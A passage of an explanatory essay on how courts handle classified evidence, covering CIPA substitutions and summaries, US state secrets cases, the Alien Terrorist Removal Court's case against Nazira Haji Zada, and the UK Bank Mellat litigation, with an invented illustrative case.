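Zaid has spent more than thirty years representing federal employees, contractors and whistleblowers in disputes with the government, and many of his clients come from the intelligence agencies. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of Zaid and several other prominent people. Zaid sued in May. One of his lawyers was Lowell, who later defended Bolton.

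On 23 December 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce its revocation of Zaid's security clearance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* summarises his reasons. He accepted that courts may not second-guess the government's prediction about whether someone can be trusted with secrets, but held that they may review how it revokes a clearance. Zaid had received no individual assessment, and the evidence suggested that the government was retaliating against him for the clients he had represented. Ali also found that the revocation interfered with those clients' right to choose their lawyer.

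The government appealed in January 2026. In a brief the next month, it argued that the Constitution leaves access to secrets to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported that at the hearing on 14 May, the government's lawyer said courts could not review the revocation of a security clearance whatever the reason, even if the president had acted because of someone's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

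The government can reasonably say that judges are badly placed to predict who will leak, but its argument would also protect clearance revocations unrelated to leaks, including one meant to weaken the other side in a case. In a criminal case, if no defence lawyer has the clearance to read the evidence and the government still will not disclose it, the judge can penalise the prosecution or even dismiss the charges. But if the court can find another cleared lawyer, the case goes on and the defendant loses the lawyer who knew it best.

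Zaid has his clearance back, according to the news site Law & Crime, but only under a preliminary order that applies to him alone. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that filed a brief supporting him, lists the appeal as awaiting a decision.

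## How substitutions and summaries are written and tested

Bolton pleaded guilty before anyone had to decide how much of his diary a jury could read. If a case gets further and the judge rules that the defence can use a classified document, prosecutors can ask to replace it with an unclassified substitute. The defendant's chances may depend on the substitute's wording, and some defendants never see the original.

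### The three forms and the standard

The simplest form is deletion, in which the government blacks out the secret parts of a document and hands over the rest. A summary restates the contents in new words. In an admission of facts, the government concedes whatever the document would have tended to prove, so nobody needs to see it.

In the United States, section 4 of CIPA allows deletions, summaries and admissions of fact in discovery. At trial, section 6(c) allows summaries and admissions, and section 8 lets the judge admit a document with the classified parts removed, unless fairness requires the jury to consider the whole document.

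Under section 6(c), the judge must accept a summary or admission that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the classified information would. The members of Congress who settled the final text explained that they did not intend exact equivalence, and that losing an insignificant tactical advantage should not rule out a substitution. For example, a defense lawyer might like to show the jury a page stamped "Top Secret," but can defend the client without it.

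Government lawyers usually write the substitution. They may show the original to cleared counsel and work out the wording with them, but need not. Unlike section 4, section 6(c) requires a hearing, and the judge must close it if the Attorney General asks. The Attorney General can also submit a sworn statement explaining why the information is classified and how disclosure would damage national security, and can require the judge to read it in private.

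The judge compares the original with the replacement and asks whether the defendant has lost anything that matters to the defence. To do this, the judge must know what the defence is. The judge does not reconsider whether the document should have been classified.

If no substitution or summary is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the dismissal or lesser penalty takes effect only after the government has had a chance to appeal and then to allow disclosure. Prosecutors therefore risk little by offering a thin summary, because they can still release the document if they lose.

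### An invented report in three versions

Suppose prosecutors charge Ruth Keller, who sells industrial equipment, with knowingly supplying vacuum pumps to a foreign missile programme through a dealer called Orlan. She signed the sale on 2 May. She says that Orlan deceived her. An intelligence agency holds this report:

> (1) A waiter at the Hotel Astra has been giving us information for money since January. (2) On 28 April he heard Orlan tell Keller that her pumps were for a hospital. (3) Keller asked for proof, and Orlan showed her a letter from the hospital. (4) The waiter thinks she knew the letter was forged, because she laughed when she read it. (5) He has been wrong about Orlan's customers before.

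The report helps Keller a good deal. Orlan lied to her and she asked for proof, both before she signed. The only person who thinks she saw through the lie is a paid informer with a poor record.

**Deletion.** To protect the waiter, the agency blacks out the first and last sentences, the date and every mention of him. Keller can still argue that Orlan deceived her and that she checked his story. But the jury would also read about the laugh, and she could no longer show that the person who drew a conclusion from it was unreliable. Without the date, prosecutors could suggest that Orlan gave her the hospital story after the sale, in case anyone asked. She could supply the date only by testifying, and the jury might not believe her.

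Prosecutors might summarise the report this way: "The government has information that Orlan claimed in the spring that the pumps were for medical use, and that Keller appeared sceptical." Each part has some basis in the report, but the summary leaves out most of her defence. It omits the letter and her request for proof, and it presents the waiter's guess as an observation.

A fairer summary might read: "In late April, before the sale, Orlan told Keller that the pumps were for a hospital. She asked for proof, and he showed her a letter. The person who reported this thought Keller knew the letter was forged, but had been wrong about Orlan's customers before." This preserves nearly all of Keller's defence, although the jury would not learn that the informer was paid. The agency might still object, because she could try to remember who was standing near the table.

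**Admission of facts.** The government could admit that, before 2 May, Orlan told Keller the pumps were for a hospital and showed her a letter when she asked for proof. This may be better for Keller than the original, because prosecutors could no longer dispute the conversation and the jury would not hear about the laugh. It would also protect the waiter better than the fair summary does. Prosecutors would dislike it because it concedes much of her case.

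The best version for Keller would change if her defence changed. If she said she had never met Orlan and a colleague had handled the sale, an admission that she had spoken to Orlan would hurt her. She would then need the date, the hotel and the waiter's record to show that he had seen someone else.

### Slanted wording and missing facts

A real summary went wrong in a similar way in the prosecution of Pirouz Sedaghaty, an Oregon tree surgeon known as Pete Seda. He had helped set up the American branch of the Saudi charity Al-Haramain. In 2000 an engineer in England gave the branch $150,000 for relief in Chechnya. Prosecutors said Seda had falsified a tax return to hide that the money was going to Chechen fighters. Seda blamed his accountant for the errors and said he had wanted to help refugees.

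The government acknowledged before the trial that it held classified information that helped Seda, and offered a two-sentence summary. According to the first sentence, the government had "obtained information" that an Al-Haramain worker called Al-Sanad was responsible for passing the money to a representative of a man linked to the fighters. According to the second, Al-Sanad "has claimed" that the money was for needy Chechen families. The drafters had attributed the helpful part to Al-Sanad but presented the damaging part as information the government had obtained.

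Seda asked for "an uneditorialized summary" or the underlying documents. Prosecutors were willing to let the jury read their summary, which the trial judge had approved, but would not change it. Seda decided not to use it.

On appeal, in *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013), Judges McKeown and Tallman disagreed about how much this mattered. McKeown's majority opinion held that a summary must be neutral and that this one was slanted. The wording alone might not have been enough to reject it, but the summary also left out facts that helped Seda and context that the jury needed. She applied the section 6(c) standard, although the summary had begun as a response to Seda's discovery requests. Tallman thought that the evidence was inadmissible hearsay and that Seda had given up his objection. McKeown had a good answer on hearsay, since prosecutors had agreed to put the summary before the jury.

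The court ordered a new trial, partly because of the summary. Prosecutors had also withheld evidence that could have discredited an important witness, and agents had taken more from Seda's computers than their warrant allowed.

McKeown saw no sign of bad faith, but thought the government had looked with "tunnel vision" at the issues it considered relevant. This mistake is harder to prevent than deliberate slanting, because a prosecutor can leave out the fact that matters most to the defence without realising its importance. Seda's lawyers had given the trial judge a private account of their defence to help him spot such facts. He still approved the summary, after a review of the classified material that McKeown called meticulous.

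The defence could do little more. Seda's lawyers had security clearances, but the court held that this did not entitle them to read the government's classified filings. A former head of human intelligence at the Defense Department analysed the documents for the defence without seeing them, and McKeown dismissed his views as speculation. She explained the summary's flaws more fully in a separate classified opinion, so the public opinion does not identify the missing facts.

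Sometimes the defence needs detail for its cumulative effect. Lewis Libby, the former White House official, was accused of lying about his conversations with reporters. His lawyers said he might have misremembered them because he was dealing with much graver matters. In 2006 the two sides argued at length before Judge Reggie Walton about how to describe those matters to a jury without revealing secrets. A summary such as "Libby attended briefings on terrorism" might be accurate without conveying why he might have forgotten a conversation. The defence also needed a way to connect the briefings to his memory. In *United States v. Libby*, Walton later recorded his ruling on a defence request to present evidence of Libby's state of mind without calling him to testify.

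### Summaries in place of witnesses

Prosecutors charged Zacarias Moussaoui in connection with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and sought the death penalty. He admitted belonging to al-Qaeda but said he was meant to take part in later attacks. He wanted evidence from three captured al-Qaeda members. The government refused to let his lawyers question them because it believed any interruption to their interrogation would badly damage its efforts to get information.

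The government offered written statements instead. Officials had recorded the men's answers in reports for the military and the intelligence agencies. Moussaoui's lawyers received summaries containing the passages from these reports about him and the attacks. Prosecutors then used the summaries to draft the statements for the jury.

The trial judge rejected the statements and thought that nothing based on these reports could be adequate. On appeal, in *United States v. Moussaoui*, Chief Judge Wilkins (2004) used CIPA's standard as a guide, though the statute did not strictly apply to a request for witnesses. He concluded that adequate statements were possible, because the officials were trying to prevent further attacks and so had a strong interest in getting accurate answers and reporting them accurately. But he agreed that the prosecutors' statements were inadequate. For one witness, they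 had left out information that helped Moussaoui and added at least one incriminating inference that the witness's own words did not support.

Wilkins therefore had Moussaoui's lawyers first choose passages from the summaries, keeping the exact wording as far as possible. Prosecutors could then object or ask for additions, and the trial judge would compile the result. Only Moussaoui could put the compilation in evidence. The jury would learn that the statements covered weeks or months and that members of the prosecution team had contributed to the process that produced them. Wilkins also told the trial judge to let Moussaoui submit questions, although the officials would not have to use them.

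Prosecutors wanted to balance each helpful statement with a damaging one from the same witness. Wilkins would allow an addition only if it explained or clarified the passage the defence had chosen. For example, he said prosecutors could not add a second sentence that was merely the witness's speculation. In Keller's case, the same approach would probably keep out the waiter's guess about her laugh.

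Judge Gregory, who dissented in part, thought that better editing could not solve the main problem. The summaries did not answer the questions Moussaoui would have asked the three men directly, such as whether he had taken part in the September 11 attacks or known about them, and the jury could not watch them answer. The officials also passed on only what they thought had intelligence value, so they might have left out a remark that cleared Moussaoui but revealed nothing useful about al-Qaeda. Wilkins thought this unlikely and saw no evidence that it had happened. Gregory replied that the material was so secret that neither the court nor Moussaoui could have found such evidence.

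Wilkins answered that a substitution need not offer every benefit of questioning a witness. Judge Williams agreed with him. The lack of interaction troubled her, but she accepted the arrangement because Moussaoui could use every favourable statement while prosecutors could not introduce incriminating ones. That is an advantage for the defence, but Gregory's point is hard to dismiss when the answer to an unasked question could decide whether a man is eligible for execution. Gregory would have ruled out the death penalty for that reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that Moussaoui's later guilty plea ended the litigation over access to the witnesses.

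Other judges have since extended the idea. In 2011 a Maryland court relied on *Moussaoui* in the prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency employee. It let the government offer substitutions for unclassified information because another statute protected the agency's activities from disclosure.

### When the jury sees more than the defendant

Prosecutors charged Abu Ali with supporting al-Qaeda and conspiring to assassinate the US president. Their evidence included two short messages from May and June 2003, which they said he had exchanged with an al-Qaeda contact after Saudi officers raided safe houses in Medina. One mentioned "the children's sickness", which prosecutors said was code for the raids and arrests.

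Abu Ali and his two chosen lawyers, who lacked clearances, received the messages with some identifying and forensic details blacked out. The jury received the complete versions, as did Nina Ginsberg, a cleared lawyer whom the court had appointed to help defend him. Ginsberg questioned a communications company's records manager about the messages in a closed hearing that Abu Ali could not attend.

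In *United States v. Ali* (2008), the Fourth Circuit accepted the deletions and the closed hearings. But it held that the trial judge had violated the Constitution by giving the jury a fuller version of the documents than the defendant received. The Sixth Amendment guarantees defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the court thought this must include seeing the documents those witnesses present. It refused to weigh this right against the need for secrecy. Prosecutors can declassify a document, find an effective substitute or do without it, but they cannot "hide the evidence from the defendant, but give it to the jury".

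American criminal trials differ most sharply on this point from closed material procedures, in which the document itself can stay secret even when the law requires a gist.

Abu Ali's conviction stood because the judges found that the error had made no difference. He knew the full wording of the messages, their dates and the other person's name. He had also told Saudi interrogators he had been in contact with that person, and he did not deny at trial that the messages were his. He argued on appeal that the deletions had stopped him from looking for an alibi, but the argument was weak because his version included the dates.

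The defendant had wanted to know when the US government obtained the messages. He hoped to use the date to show that American officials had been working with the Saudis who interrogated him, which might have kept his confessions out of the trial. The trial judge found that US intelligence had obtained the messages before his arrest and without Saudi help. If that was right, the date would not have helped him, but he could not investigate the finding himself. A line of defence can depend on a date that the person redacting it sees as an administrative detail.

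### Testimony in code

The jury in Abu Ali's trial received the messages through the silent witness method. In this method, the witness, judge, lawyers and jurors each have a copy of a classified document. The witness refers to a place in it, such as "the name in line four", or uses a code such as "Country A", instead of reading it aloud. The jurors can look up the reference, but the public cannot tell what it means. Normally the defendant has the same copy as the jury, so the method keeps the information secret only from the public. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether the method would have been proper if Abu Ali had received the full version.

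Prosecutors tried to use the method to show the court, the jury and the lawyers substantial quantities of secret material in their case against two former officials of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, whom they accused of obtaining and disclosing classified information. Judge T.S. Ellis rejected the plan in *United States v. Rosen* (2007) because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, using the method for all the classified evidence without justifying it item by item would in effect have closed the trial.

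The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2007) reported that Ellis also thought the plan "virtually guarantees" confusion among jurors and could bias their view of how sensitive the information was. This was a serious problem because its sensitivity was part of what prosecutors had to prove. Coded testimony also makes cross-examination clumsy. A defence lawyer who wanted to show that a supposed secret had already appeared in a newspaper could not read out the article beside the document, but would have to ask whether line four resembled line nine and rely on jurors to be looking at the right pages.

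Prosecutors then proposed a narrower plan, which Ellis considered in a sealed hearing over eleven days. Under the test in Ellis's second opinion in *United States v. Rosen* (2007), they had to show an overriding reason for closing part of the trial, close no more of it than necessary, and have no reasonable alternative. The plan also had to leave the defendants with substantially the same ability to defend themselves as they would have if everyone could discuss the evidence openly and without codes. This last condition applies the section 6(c) standard to how people talk about a document as well as to the document itself.

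*AIPAC Court Adopts Silent Witness Rule* (Aftergood, 2007) reports that this time Ellis let prosecutors use the method to present certain surveillance recordings to the jury. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, before a jury heard any coded testimony.

The case of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer later convicted of leaking to a journalist, involved both substitutions and concealed names. Prosecutors wanted to redact some of their own exhibits. His lawyers argued that CIPA is meant for secrets the defence needs, so the government must declassify any secret it wants to use itself or leave it out. The trial court allowed limited substitutions and redactions, and gave its reasons in a sealed hearing.

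Prosecutors also wanted to keep some witnesses' real names from both the jury and the defence. The appeal court held in 2013 that the defence must have the names, because Sterling might know some of the witnesses and need that knowledge to challenge them. The jurors did not need the names to reach a verdict. Sterling worried that using screens and false names for witnesses would suggest he had leaked something very sensitive, which he disputed. The court thought the trial judge could prevent this by telling jurors not to infer guilt from the security measures.

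## Who loses when the accused cannot be told enough

Sometimes no wording can tell the accused enough without giving away the secret. In the invented Leeds case, only Martin, Farrow and the informer knew about the payment, so mentioning it could expose the informer. When this happens, one side has to lose for a reason unrelated to who is right. Which side loses under the law depends on the kind of case, and this affects how the party holding the secret behaves long before a judge rules.

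### When the accuser has to give up the evidence

Rule 38 lets SIAC act against the Home Secretary if she withholds a document after SIAC has decided that the appellant should have it or a summary of it. If the document supports her case, SIAC can forbid her to rely on it. If it might help the appellant, that ban would not penalise the Home Secretary, so SIAC can make her concede the point or drop part of her argument. The Justice and Security Act gives civil judges the same powers.

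The Home Secretary faces this choice only when SIAC disagrees with her about the danger. If SIAC agrees that mentioning the payment would expose the informer, the allegation stays closed, and SIAC can still rely on it to decide the appeal.

After *AF*, the government could be right that disclosure would endanger an informer and still lose a control order. In 2010 the courts went further and quashed the already revoked orders against AF and AE with effect from the day they were made, which allowed the two men to seek damages.

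A government in that position has a good reason to look for evidence it can show Martin, for example by having police watch the next meeting at the café. It also has a reason to look for a procedure that lets it disclose less. If it can deport him instead of restricting him, it can use the informer's report and tell him nothing. A strict disclosure rule in one court may therefore give the accused little protection if the accuser can choose a court with a looser rule.

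### When the prosecution loses the charge

American prosecutors can lose the whole case under section 6(e) of the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA). If no substitute for the classified evidence is adequate and the Attorney General still blocks disclosure, the judge must dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty, such as striking a witness's testimony.

Joseph Fernandez ran the CIA's station in Costa Rica in the mid-1980s, while officials in Ronald Reagan's White House were secretly helping to arm the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the affair, charged him with lying to investigators about his part in it. Fernandez wanted to tell the jury about CIA programmes in Costa Rica and CIA stations elsewhere in Central America, to support his claim that he had told the truth and had no reason to lie. Judge Claude Hilton agreed that Fernandez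 needed this information and found the proposed substitutes for it inadequate. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh refused to release the information, and in November 1989 Hilton dismissed the whole case. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Fernandez* (1990).

Walsh had wanted to continue the case and maintained that much of the information was already public, but he could not overrule Thornburgh. Section 6(e) deters the people who control the secret from refusing disclosure if they also want the conviction. They may not want it when the defendant is one of their own former officers, and refusing disclosure then ends an embarrassing trial without losing them anything they wanted.

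In an ordinary prosecution, the penalty for withholding secret evidence mostly takes effect before anyone is charged, because prosecutors ask the agencies what they would be willing to release and then decide not to bring some cases. Nobody outside government can count those cases. After bringing charges, prosecutors can still avoid the penalty by narrowing the case. In January 1989 the independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, dropped the two main charges against Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the Contra affair, because the administration would not release secrets needed to try them. North still stood trial on the remaining charges.

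### When the claimant loses

The informer in *Carnduff v Rock* lost because he was the claimant. To decide whether West Midlands Police owed him money, a judge would have had to find out what he told them, what officers did with it and whether they already knew it. Lord Justice Waller, who dissented, would have let the claim proceed further before anyone decided it was untriable. Carnduff complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his application inadmissible in 2004.

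American law had reached the same result for spies more than a century earlier. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who had spied for the Union in the Civil War sued for breach of contract. *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information* (Liu, 2009) explains that the Supreme Court dismissed the claim and confirmed in 2005 that courts still may not hear disputes over espionage contracts. An agency can therefore promise to pay an informer and then refuse. Its main reason to keep the promise is that it will want other informers in future, but they may never find out how it treated earlier ones.

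The state secrets privilege covers a much wider range of civil cases. It took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), brought by the widows of three civilians who died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the trial judge, so the judge ruled for the widows on negligence. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally and that the judge must then be satisfied that disclosure carries a reasonable danger to national security. If satisfied, the judge should not insist on reading the document. A claimant's need for the evidence can lead the judge to examine the government's claim more closely, but it cannot defeat a valid claim.

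The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded them. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified accident report. It contained little about the secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. Courts refused to reopen the case, partly because details of the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953. Even if they were, the government had used the privilege to withhold evidence of its own negligence that it could probably have separated from the secrets.

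A claimant who loses a document can sometimes continue with other evidence. But in *Halkin v. Helms* (1982), the court dismissed the suit because the claimants could show that the CIA had targeted them but not that anyone had intercepted their messages.

Liu also describes a case that came close to a closed judgment. Molerio said the FBI had rejected his job application because of his father's links with socialist organisations. The FBI replied that its reason was lawful but secret. The appeal judges read the reason in private, agreed that it was a valid defence, and dismissed his claim because the FBI could not present that defence in open court. Molerio never saw the evidence and had no special advocate to challenge it.

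Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued over his detention at a secret CIA site. The Fourth Circuit dismissed his case in 2007 without deciding whether his claim was true. It did not let him try to prove the claim with evidence that was not secret, because any trial would have had to examine how the CIA operated. Five years later, the European Court of Human Rights found his account established beyond reasonable doubt in a case he brought against Macedonia, whose officials had handed him to the CIA.

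Binyam Mohamed and Bisher al-Rawi sued in both the United States and Britain at almost the same time. In the American case, they and three others sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly arranging the flights that took them to be tortured. A panel of the Ninth Circuit let the suit continue in 2009, but a larger panel dismissed it by six votes to five in September 2010. Both men were also claimants in *Al Rawi*, which the British government settled two months later. The defendants and allegations were different, so this is not a clean comparison. But the British government could not get the case dismissed just by invoking secrecy, and at that point it could not use its secret evidence in a closed procedure either, so it had a reason to pay that the American government lacked.

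If the claimant bears the loss, a defendant who holds the secret does best by claiming as much secrecy as a judge will accept. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2009 would have required judges to examine the information itself and limited the state secrets privilege to cases of significant harm, but neither became law.

### When both sides stay where they were

In 1988 the US Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The work fell behind schedule, and in January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract, blamed the companies and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had paid them. The companies said the delay happened because the government had failed to share what it knew about building stealth aircraft. The government answered that a court could not decide that question without revealing how stealth aircraft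 work.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court left both sides with the money they had when the companies sued. The companies kept the $1.35 billion they had already received, but did not get the further $1.2 billion or so they wanted. They had produced enough evidence to make their defence plausible, so a ruling for the government would have let it win by preventing them from presenting that defence. A ruling for the companies would have made the government pay for a failure that nobody had proved. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that both sides knew they were contracting about secret technology and had accepted the risk that a court might be unable to settle a dispute over it. The remaining litigation ended in 2014, when the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

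The outcome of this apparently even-handed rule depends on which side holds the money. If the Navy had agreed to pay only on delivery, the same rule would have left the companies with nothing. A contractor who knows this will ask for payment in stages, while a government will pay as late as it can. The rule is easier to defend between two large organisations that can bargain over payment in advance than it would be for El-Masri, who had agreed to nothing and would be left with the harm he had already suffered.

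### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

In 1996 the US Congress created a court for deporting people on secret evidence, but for thirty years the government never brought it a case. Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) sets out its rules. The Attorney General applies in secret to one of five federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the person is an "alien terrorist" and that the ordinary deportation process would put national security at risk. The person then has a public hearing, with a right to a lawyer. The government need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

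The government can use classified evidence that the judge reads alone, but it must write an unclassified summary for the accused. The judge decides whether the summary is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If it is not, the government can revise it. If the judge also rejects the revision, the hearing normally ends and the government loses, subject to appeal.

That is tougher on the accuser than deportation in SIAC, where the appellant has no right to a gist. The statute makes the government choose between letting a dangerous person stay and disclosing secrets, at least to the extent of an adequate summary. Yet a senior Justice Department official, describing the court in HSToday's *DOJ Launches First Alien Terrorist Removal Case Against Afghan*, said the government "should not have to choose". Axios' *Trump DOJ's new deportation path* (2026) suggested this choice could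 be why the court had been idle for so long.

The hearing can still continue without a summary if the judge finds that the person's presence in the country and giving them a summary would each probably cause "serious and irreparable harm" to national security, or death or serious injury. The accused then gets a notice that no summary is possible. If the accused is a permanent resident, the judge must appoint a special attorney, who can read the classified evidence and challenge its truth but cannot reveal it to the accused or to the accused's other lawyers. A tourist or a student gets no special attorney, so nobody on their side sees the classified evidence.

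SIAC must have a special advocate, though it can proceed without a gist. The American statute calls for a summary, and provides the special attorney for hearings held without a summary. On a strict reading, a permanent resident who gets a short but acceptable summary could have nobody to test the evidence behind it.

### The case against Nazira Haji Zada

Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan, moved to the United States as a permanent resident in 2018. Her husband had worked at Bagram, then an American air base in Afghanistan. In October 2024 the authorities arrested her son and son-in-law for planning a mass shooting on Election Day in the name of Islamic State. Both later pleaded guilty to related charges. Prosecutors did not charge her, but on 15 July 2026 the government asked the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to deport her. FBI agents arrested her at her home in Texas on 28 July and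 flew her to Washington.

Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, describes Haji Zada's first hearing two days later. Chief Judge Joan Ericksen asked the government's lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to explain the allegations in plain English. He said the government had determined that Haji Zada was an "alien terrorist". Ericksen asked him to elaborate, and he said much the same. When she asked a third time, he read out the unclassified summary almost word for word. According to the summary, Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to Islamic State, supported the plot, indoctrinated her children and planned to move them to territory the group controlled.

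One of her lawyers, Matthew Farley, complained that the summary was "just a few paragraphs" and said the defence would contest its adequacy. His complaint had merit, because being told that she "supported" the plot did not tell her what she was supposed to have done, or when, so she could do little more than deny it.

Outsiders could check one of the prosecutors' claims, that she had signed a contract to sell the family's house. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reports that the sale had already come up in her son-in-law's criminal case. His lawyers said the FBI got the claim from his messages to a supposed Islamic State recruiter, and that he later told the FBI those messages were false. Property records show that the family still owns the house. She might have signed a contract that fell through, and the other allegations might be true. Still, the defence could investigate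 the alleged contract, which it could not do with the allegation of "support".

Ericksen said she would handle the classified evidence with "a CIPA model in mind". She expected the government to justify withholding each item, and presumed that defence lawyers with security clearances could read the evidence. One of Haji Zada's two lawyers already had a clearance. O'Byrne offered the lawyers 177 pages of other material and pointed to the statute's exception for hearings without a summary. He may have meant that lawyers can see the secret evidence only when there is no summary. Ericksen told him to put his argument in writing, and said she would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind.

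But CIPA is for criminal trials, where prosecutors cannot convict a defendant with documents hidden from him. In the removal court, such documents can be the government's main evidence, so it matters much more whether the defence's lawyers can read them.

According to a defence motion quoted in Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026), the government would not show the detainee's lawyers the evidence "absent an order from the Court". The lawyers said they would go into the hearing on her release, set for 11 August, "completely blind". The statute requires a permanent resident seeking release to show that she will not flee or endanger anyone, which is difficult when she does not know what she is accused of doing.

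On 10 August Ericksen cancelled the hearing. She ordered the government to list all the unclassified facts it relied on and to explain, item by item, why showing the classified evidence to the defence lawyers would be dangerous. The government had until that Friday to comply, and the defence then had a week to respond. This was probably the most useful order she could have made for the defence, but it also meant that Haji Zada would spend more of August in a Washington jail that, according to its website, did not allow her to have visitors.

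Haji Zada's lawyers pressed for a quick release hearing. They also had to ask permission to file their motion publicly, because it quoted one of the government's documents. Kramer, Farley and Petras (2026) told the court in *Request for Public Filing* that the government had marked all the electronic material it gave them as confidential. In the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order* (2026), dated 17 August, Judge Ericksen set the release hearing for 27 August and postponed the constitutional arguments until both sides had briefed them. She also asked the lawyers to say who would supervise Haji Zada if she were released, because the court could not find a judicial agency with authority to do so.

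On 20 August Ericksen postponed the hearing again, this time at the request of both sides. The public order gave no reason. According to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), sealed papers dated the same day show that Haji Zada had waived her right to challenge her detention and agreed to her deportation, and that Ericksen had ordered her removal. The public found out on 11 September, when the court unsealed the papers and the Justice Department announced that she had been deported. She had accepted the label "alien terrorist" and given up her permanent residence.

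Nobody seems to have ruled on whether the summary's few paragraphs were enough. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Public Filings*, as of the end of August, lists a classified government filing in support of approving the summary, but no decision on it. By then Ericksen had ordered the removal, so she no longer had a reason to decide. The list also shows no order giving the defence lawyers the classified evidence, which they said they had never been allowed to review.

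Her reasons for agreeing are unclear. She may have known that the secret evidence was strong. The agreement also kept her admission out of any criminal case, which would have mattered to her, since her son was serving fifteen years. Her lawyers said that her consent "should not be seen as an endorsement of this court's legitimacy", and predicted that a judge would strike the court down as soon as someone challenged its legitimacy.

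The government loses in this court if it cannot tell the accused enough, but only after a judge has rejected its summary twice, and even then it can appeal. The accused can spend that time in jail, so the government has little reason to hurry or to offer a fuller summary at the start.

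## Companies and state-owned bodies accused on secret evidence

British courts first set a minimum level of disclosure to protect people who had lost their liberty. A government cannot jail or deport a company, but it can shut one out of a market over a weekend, and the company may then have to answer secret evidence about its customers, owners or technology. Companies have some advantages over a person like Nazira Haji Zada because they keep records and can pay for years of litigation. Unlike her, though, a large company may need a fairly exact allegation before it can find the right file, because nobody in it knows everything it has done.

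### The order against Bank Mellat

On Friday 9 October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, from 10.30 the following Monday morning. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows such an order if the Treasury reasonably believes that another country's nuclear weapons programme poses a significant risk to British interests.

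Bank Mellat had some 1,800 branches and nearly 20 million customers, mostly in Iran. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013) records that it was issuing letters of credit worth over $11 billion, about a quarter of them for business done in the UK. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The bank estimated that the Treasury's order cost it $25 million a year in revenue. It also could not withdraw €183 million deposited with its part-owned subsidiary in London.

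The bank asked the High Court to set the order aside. The Treasury said some of its evidence was too sensitive for the bank to see, and Mr Justice Mitting agreed to a closed material procedure. The bank got two special advocates and a gist of this evidence. One of the advocates, Martin Chamberlain, was later the judge in the cases of Ansari and al-Libi.

Mitting also made the Treasury disclose some material that it had first tried to keep closed. A Treasury official, James Robertson, then served a fuller and more specific statement. He alleged that Bank Mellat had run accounts for Iran's atomic energy organisation, mainly through a company called Novin. He also alleged that the bank had served two senior officials of the body behind Iran's ballistic missiles, a Mr Taghizadeh and a Mr Esbati, and had banked for Doostan International, a trading intermediary linked to the nuclear programme.

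The bank could check names against its files, and its answers seriously weakened the Treasury's case. It had reduced its dealings with Novin after the UN Security Council listed the company, and eventually ended them. It had investigated Doostan in good faith and found nothing suspicious. It could not identify the two officials, because their names are very common in Iran, and Mitting was not satisfied that the bank had ever served them. He found that the bank conscientiously operated a system for avoiding customers on the UN list and that, contrary to what the Treasury had believed, the Iranian government did not control the bank.

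He nevertheless upheld the order in June 2010. He thought even a careful bank could end up paying for weapons parts, because it sees only paperwork, which can describe innocent goods.

### Twenty minutes in closed session

Mitting wrote an open judgment and a much shorter closed one. He referred to the closed judgment twice in the open one, to explain why he was satisfied that Novin and Doostan had helped the nuclear programme. The Court of Appeal read the closed judgment and held a short closed hearing, but saw no need to refer to either in its reasons.

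When the case reached the Supreme Court, the Treasury asked the justices to read the closed judgment too. A majority held that they could, because Parliament had let the court hear appeals from "any" judgment of the Court of Appeal, and some of those judgments are partly closed. Lord Hope dissented because he thought the court could consider secret evidence only if Parliament had expressly allowed it.

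The bank's own lawyers said the justices did not need to read the closed judgment, and the special advocates, who had seen it, agreed. The bank did not dispute the findings about Novin and Doostan, only whether they justified the order. The court had asked for a note of the points the Treasury wanted to make. In one paragraph of the note, the Treasury referred to a sentence of the closed judgment and wrote, "This point is important in its own right". The justices repeatedly asked the Treasury's counsel, Tim Eicke, for the subject of the point, without the details, but he declined to give it.

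The judges went into closed session anyway, by a bare majority, for about twenty minutes. Lord Neuberger, who was in that majority, explained that they strongly suspected the session would not change the result. But they were thinking of ruling against the Treasury, and did not want to do so without reading material that the Treasury said might save its case.

The closed judgment made no difference to the appeal. Lord Neuberger said that at most it "put some evidential flesh on some fairly bare bones". Lord Hope called the Treasury's conduct in the appeal "a misuse of the procedure".

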